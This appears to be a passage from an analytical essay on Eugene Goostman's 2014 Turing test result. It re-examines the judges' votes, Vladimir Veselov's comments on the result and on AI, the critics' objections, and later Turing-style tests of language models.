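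After five rounds, every judge in the session had met each program and each person once. Each session had 25 games, for a total of 150 games, which included 150 conversations with machines and 150 with people. Eugene took part in 30 games, one with each judge. The judges were volunteers and included a professor of AI, a member of the House of Lords and two actors.

The public could not check the result at first because the organisers had released neither the transcripts nor the current version of the program (Slate, 2014). The ten conversations in which judges failed to identify Eugene as a machine appeared a year later (Coventry University, *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges*, 2015). The published set omits the other 20, in which judges recognised it as a machine, so it shows Eugene at its most successful.

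Even so, the ten conversations are not very different from Aaronson's. Eugene gave between four and nine replies in each. It asked where the judge was from in all ten and asked about the judge's job in seven. One judge claimed to live in "a prison of abstractions", and Eugene replied, "Tell me more about Prison. I like to learn about different places!" That judge marked Eugene as a teenage boy who was not a native speaker of English.

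Warwick and Shah credit Eugene's success to its stock questions, its character and an occasional spelling mistake, but admit that some of their explanation is guesswork. The questions are the most convincing part of the explanation. They used up time and kept the judge talking, while the hidden people often gave short, dull answers. The boy's age mattered less than one might expect, since Eugene gave it in only one of the ten conversations and one judge took it for an adult native speaker.

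Nobody in these ten conversations asked Eugene anything like the camel question. One judge did ask the human participant, "How many left hands do you have?" She replied, "The same as right hands", and the judge marked her as a machine.

Shah and Warwick (2016), in *Into the Intro*, object to people who chat online with what they know is a bot and then say it is obviously a bot. They have a point that blind judging is hard. A philosophy professor and his students, who had found the 2008 test easy, were right in only five of their nine games. But Aaronson's knowledge that Eugene was a bot affected only the questions he thought to ask, not Eugene's answer about how many legs a camel has.

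### Counting the votes

Ten of the 30 judges did not mark Eugene as a machine, which is the announced 33 per cent. The common statement that a third of them took it for a human is wrong. Six did, and four were unsure. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, count "unsure" as a failure by the judge because it is not the right identification. The ten judges' verdicts, taken from the 2015 paper with the transcripts, were as follows:

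| Verdict on the hidden person | Eugene marked human | Eugene marked unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 2 |
| Machine | 2 | 1 |
| Unsure | 0 | 1 |

Four judges marked both Eugene and the person as human, although the organisers had told them that one was a machine. Only two mistook Eugene for the human and the person for the machine. Three further judges recognised Eugene but failed to identify the person as human, and counting them would raise the score to 13 out of 30. The score is therefore 7, 20, 33 or 43 per cent, depending on which mistakes count. Warwick and Shah chose 33 per cent and call it the stricter reading, but it is stricter only than 43 per cent.

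With one judge fewer, Eugene would have scored nine out of 30, exactly 30 per cent. It is unclear whether that would have been a pass, because Warwick and Shah require "more than 30%" in the paper with the transcripts and "30 % or more" in the other. Without the "unsure" votes, Eugene would have failed under either wording.

Of the other programs, Elbot scored 27 per cent, JFred 20, Ultra Hal 13 and Cleverbot 7. Elbot was only two judges behind Eugene, a gap too small to show that Eugene was the better program.

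Eugene's scores in 2012 and 2014 also cannot show that it improved. In 2014 it scored 10 out of 30. If the 30 judges were a random sample of people like them, the 95 per cent interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with the result, would run from about 19 to 51 per cent. For the 2012 score, which was likely seven out of 24, the interval runs from about 15 to 49 per cent, so the two ranges overlap almost completely. The contests also differed in difficulty, because in 2014 Eugene always appeared beside a person, while in 2012 it probably appeared beside another machine in half of the tests that counted.

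## What Veselov has said about the result and about AI

Veselov played down the Turing test in print five years before the University of Reading announced that his program had passed it. Demchenko and Veselov end their 2009 chapter by calling the test "no more than a joke of that genius British mathematician". They find the imitation game, Turing's own name for the test, exciting and clever, but "nothing but a game". They write that a bot that passed might only have been luckier than the rest, or might have met more simpletons among the judges, or had some judges with an interest in promoting it.

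Demchenko was the first author and the tone is joking, so it is hard to tell how much of this was Veselov's own opinion. But Veselov made the same main point in interviews in June 2014, after his program won.

### The game and its judges

The two authors conclude that a machine's ability to think has little to do with its ability to keep up a conversation. They base this partly on a difference between languages. Phrase reversing is much easier in English than in Russian, so an English-speaking program would converse better than a Russian-speaking one with the same ability to think. If conversation measured thought, the English-speaking program would wrongly count as the better thinker.

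This shows that a machine could think and still fail the test, as a clever person would fail in a language she barely spoke. Turing allowed for that when he asked, in a passage Warwick and Shah quote, whether machines might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. The argument does not show that a program could pass a long and searching test without thinking. The only evidence for that is that simple tricks had worked on some judges in short chats.

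Demchenko and Veselov also deny that a chatbot's failure at simple puzzles proves that machines can't think. A chatbot could use a single pattern to work out how many claws four cats have, provided somebody had typed in the number for one cat. They suggest that with the right facts and algorithms, a program might score well above the human average of 100 on an IQ test. They see the failures as evidence about whether machines can learn, and conclude that "at this time, they cannot."

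They sort the judges into seven comic types:

| Type | How they behave |
|---|---|
| The dullest | Ask the colour of milk and believe that nobody has thought of it before |
| The meanest | Tell old jokes, or ask the colour of a blue truck |
| The most literate | Cannot spell |
| The sympathetic | Give high marks to any bot that poses as a child, whatever it says |
| Intellectual gourmets | Ask what the letter M looks like upside down, which baffles people too |
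| The talkative | Want only a listener |
| The rest | Hold ordinary conversations and expect sane answers |

The paper calls the last type both the most dangerous to a chatbot and the rarest. The 2014 contest gives some reason to doubt both claims. Veselov told RFE/RL that the judges mostly asked questions like "How are you?" and "Where are you from?", though a few tried "What color is the red car?" Several of the ten judges who failed to spot Eugene had made small talk about the weather or the weekend. Without the other 20 conversations, nobody can say whether small talk exposed the program more or less often than trick questions did.

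### How large an achievement

In the University of Reading's announcement, Veselov called the result "a remarkable achievement for us" and said he hoped it would raise interest in AI and chatbots. He also said the team planned to make Eugene smarter, although development was soon on hold.

He was more reserved with journalists. He told RFE/RL that "we can't really talk about a historic step" in the development of AI, and that Eugene had passed as a "literary and psychological creation". When asked whether the program was a step towards AI or entertainment technology, he chose entertainment. He told The Calvert Journal that the test "is about imitation of humans, it's not about artificial intelligence", and that he was not sure Eugene was an achievement in computer science. In the Wall Street Journal article that RUSSOFT reposted, he said the program "simply imitates a human, it doesn't answer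 trick questions".

Demchenko was harsher. He told The Moscow Times that the test was a rare mistake by Turing and that programs pass it by cheating people. He said chatterbots are as close to AI as "radio-controlled battery-powered toys" are to a smartphone, but conceded that they could serve as a base for virtual assistants.

Veselov holds that his program passed a properly run test, but that the test does not measure intelligence. The organisers could not easily agree with the second point. Warwick and Shah write that one can argue from Turing's statements and Eugene's score that the program thinks, though they allow that five minutes may be too short to support the conclusion. Neither of Eugene's two main developers claimed that it thinks.

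Warwick was more cautious three days after the announcement. In *How the Turing Test was passed…and why it matters*, he wrote, "We should not overstate the results," and pointed out that two thirds of the judges had not been fooled (Warwick, 2014).

### The objections and his replies

Veselov told RFE/RL that he was amazed at how many of the comments were critical and "at times downright offensive". He answered three of the main objections.

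The Calvert Journal asked Veselov about Hugh Loebner's view that five minutes was too short for the test. Veselov replied that Turing had specified five minutes and that the test was therefore "formally correct". Warwick conceded that a longer conversation would give judges more clues, but gave the same answer.

The five minutes come from Turing's forecast, though, not from his description of the test. One judge, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, estimated that a judge running two chats at once might average four or five exchanges in each, according to *No, the Turing Test has not been passed*. In the same volume as Demchenko and Veselov's chapter, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor set out rules for a bet on whether a computer would pass by 2029. They gave each judge two hours with each candidate. Veselov had reason to expect that more time would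 matter, since he and Demchenko warned in their chapter that people may tire of a bot's vague answers after ten minutes. He told The Calvert Journal that some people talked to Eugene for up to an hour, but that most just wanted to prove it wasn't human.

Veselov conceded to RFE/RL that the judges were not experts and that many of them, unlike the judges at the Loebner Prize, did not know how to ask tricky questions. But Turing had wanted "average interrogators". Veselov also doubted that expert questioning tested the right thing. By then the Loebner Prize chose its four finalists by asking every program the same 15 questions, and he thought the winners "don't really resemble humans".

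This is his best reply, because Turing said elsewhere, in a remark Warwick and Shah quote, that the jury "should not be expert about machines". Experts could also misjudge the program, as one of the six judges who marked Eugene as human was a specialist in machines and robotics. Still, Veselov was conceding a good deal. If the program could not answer trick questions, its score depended on how many judges happened to ask them, which is close to the chapter's joke about simpletons.

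In response to the objection that posing as a foreign teenager lowers expectations, Veselov told The Calvert Journal that adults don't know everything either, that many people make mistakes in English, and that a chatbot like Eugene is harder to create than it looks. "Programs are not required to imitate professors," he told RFE/RL. Warwick said that nobody had told the judges to expect a teenager, and that Turing never required a machine to pose as an adult.

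These replies show that the persona broke no rule, but not that it gave no advantage. A chapter Veselov co-wrote in 2009 says that such personas can help. It asks whether it is appropriate to "cheat judges" with bots that imitate small children, people with a fixed idea or foreigners who barely speak English. According to the chapter, some judges are afraid of upsetting a real child, so they avoid confusing the bot and do not mark it down. Others lose patience with the inane conversation and turn nasty. One asked a bot that played a little girl whether her mother was a hooker. The chapter describes such characters as a shrewd way to win the Loebner Prize but "much closer to 'natural stupidity' than to 'artificial intelligence'", although Veselov's own team had entered a bot that played a 13-year-old from Odessa.

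The judges' score sheets fit the chapter better than they fit the interviews. Of the six judges who marked Eugene as human, four took it for a non-native speaker of English and two took it for a teenager. Seeming foreign probably helped Eugene more than seeming young, because it excused garbled sentences. Veselov's remark that many people make mistakes in English explains this fairly well.

*No, the Turing Test has not been passed* recalls an extreme parody of the tactic of giving a program a character from whom judges expect little, so that the program has less to do. The parody was John McCarthy's response to a program that imitated a paranoid patient. McCarthy, who invented the term "artificial intelligence", claimed to have modelled infantile autism with an electric typewriter that just hummed no matter what anyone typed, and said that experts could not tell the transcripts from real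 ones.

Critics objected that Turing's 30 per cent figure was a prediction rather than a pass mark. Veselov did not answer this objection in the three interviews. The closest he came was telling The Calvert Journal that "Turing's prediction was made 60 years ago", and his use of the word "prediction" somewhat supports the critics. Warwick did answer it, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the 30% mark was clearly stated by Alan Turing".

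Turing's own test had no such figure. *Who are you?* (2026) describes it as starting from a game in which a man pretends to be a woman and an interrogator has to tell him from a real woman. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The pass mark is therefore the error rate the human impostors achieve, which nobody at the Royal Society measured, since no men posed as women there. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* uses a simpler standard, that judges should do no better than chance. Eugene failed to meet that too, since 20 of the 30 judges identified it as a machine.

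Using 30 per cent as the pass mark also weakens the claim that Eugene Goostman was the first program to pass the Turing test. Murray Shanahan, a computing professor, makes this point in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. He cites PARRY, a program that played a person with schizophrenia and fooled 48 per cent of psychiatrists in 1972. Warwick's general answer to such precedents was that the 2014 judges could raise any subject they liked.

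The Royal Society contest was a reasonable check on Turing's forecast, and Veselov's defence of it mostly holds. Eugene did roughly what Turing had expected a machine to do by 2000, about 14 years later than he predicted. The defence fails only when the organisers or Veselov himself claim that Eugene passed the Turing test.

### What he expected of AI

Veselov thought AI was possible. "When something can be clearly defined, it can often be automated," he told RFE/RL, citing text and speech recognition as examples of human abilities that machines were acquiring. He was willing to call the complex algorithm in Google's driverless cars artificial intelligence.

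Veselov was sceptical that all-purpose AI, such as The Wall Street Journal's example of Samantha, the software companion in the film *Her*, would arrive quickly. He expected specialised systems in cars and household appliances to come first. He described to The Calvert Journal a microwave that, when its owner says "I want to cook turkey", asks which recipe to use, or even how the owner is feeling. He thought such devices could help people who are uncomfortable with technology, as well as blind people and others with disabilities. He also suggested an educational system for people with autism, and chatbots that would answer customers for companies.

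Veselov's rule that what can be defined can often be automated does not cover how machines learned to converse. Language models learn from the statistics of huge quantities of text, so nobody had to define a good conversation for them first. He never said that only what can be defined can be automated, but a programmer who had spent years writing patterns by hand would naturally think of progress in terms of definitions. The models are also general-purpose programs, which he expected to take longer to arrive.

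Veselov said more than once that he wanted the publicity to bring new people into the field. He told RFE/RL that it would be great if more schoolchildren and students gave up computer games and tried to build better robots and "genuine artificial intelligence".

### Five to ten years later

When The Calvert Journal asked Veselov whether the result was a milestone, he said, "We'll probably know in five to ten years", or by 2024. Controlled tests of language models soon after that date suggest that the result was not a milestone. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments with nearly 500 participants. Interrogators questioned a person and a program side by side, as in 2014, but had to choose one as the human. When the researchers gave the models a character to play, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 per cent. They chose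 ELIZA 23 per cent of the time, not far below the third of judges who took Eugene for a human, though the scoring differed. In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes with ChatGPT 5.2. The judges' final verdicts were 47 per cent right, 44 per cent wrong and 8 per cent undecided.

Veselov's emphasis on character has held up better than the milestone. GPT-4.5's score fell to 36 per cent without a persona. Segersven and Henttonen had ChatGPT write its own instructions for passing as human, and these allowed it to forget details, answer evasively and make light jokes, techniques that Eugene's makers had worked out by hand. ChatGPT did this in Finnish, which, like Russian, has too many word endings for phrase reversing to work.
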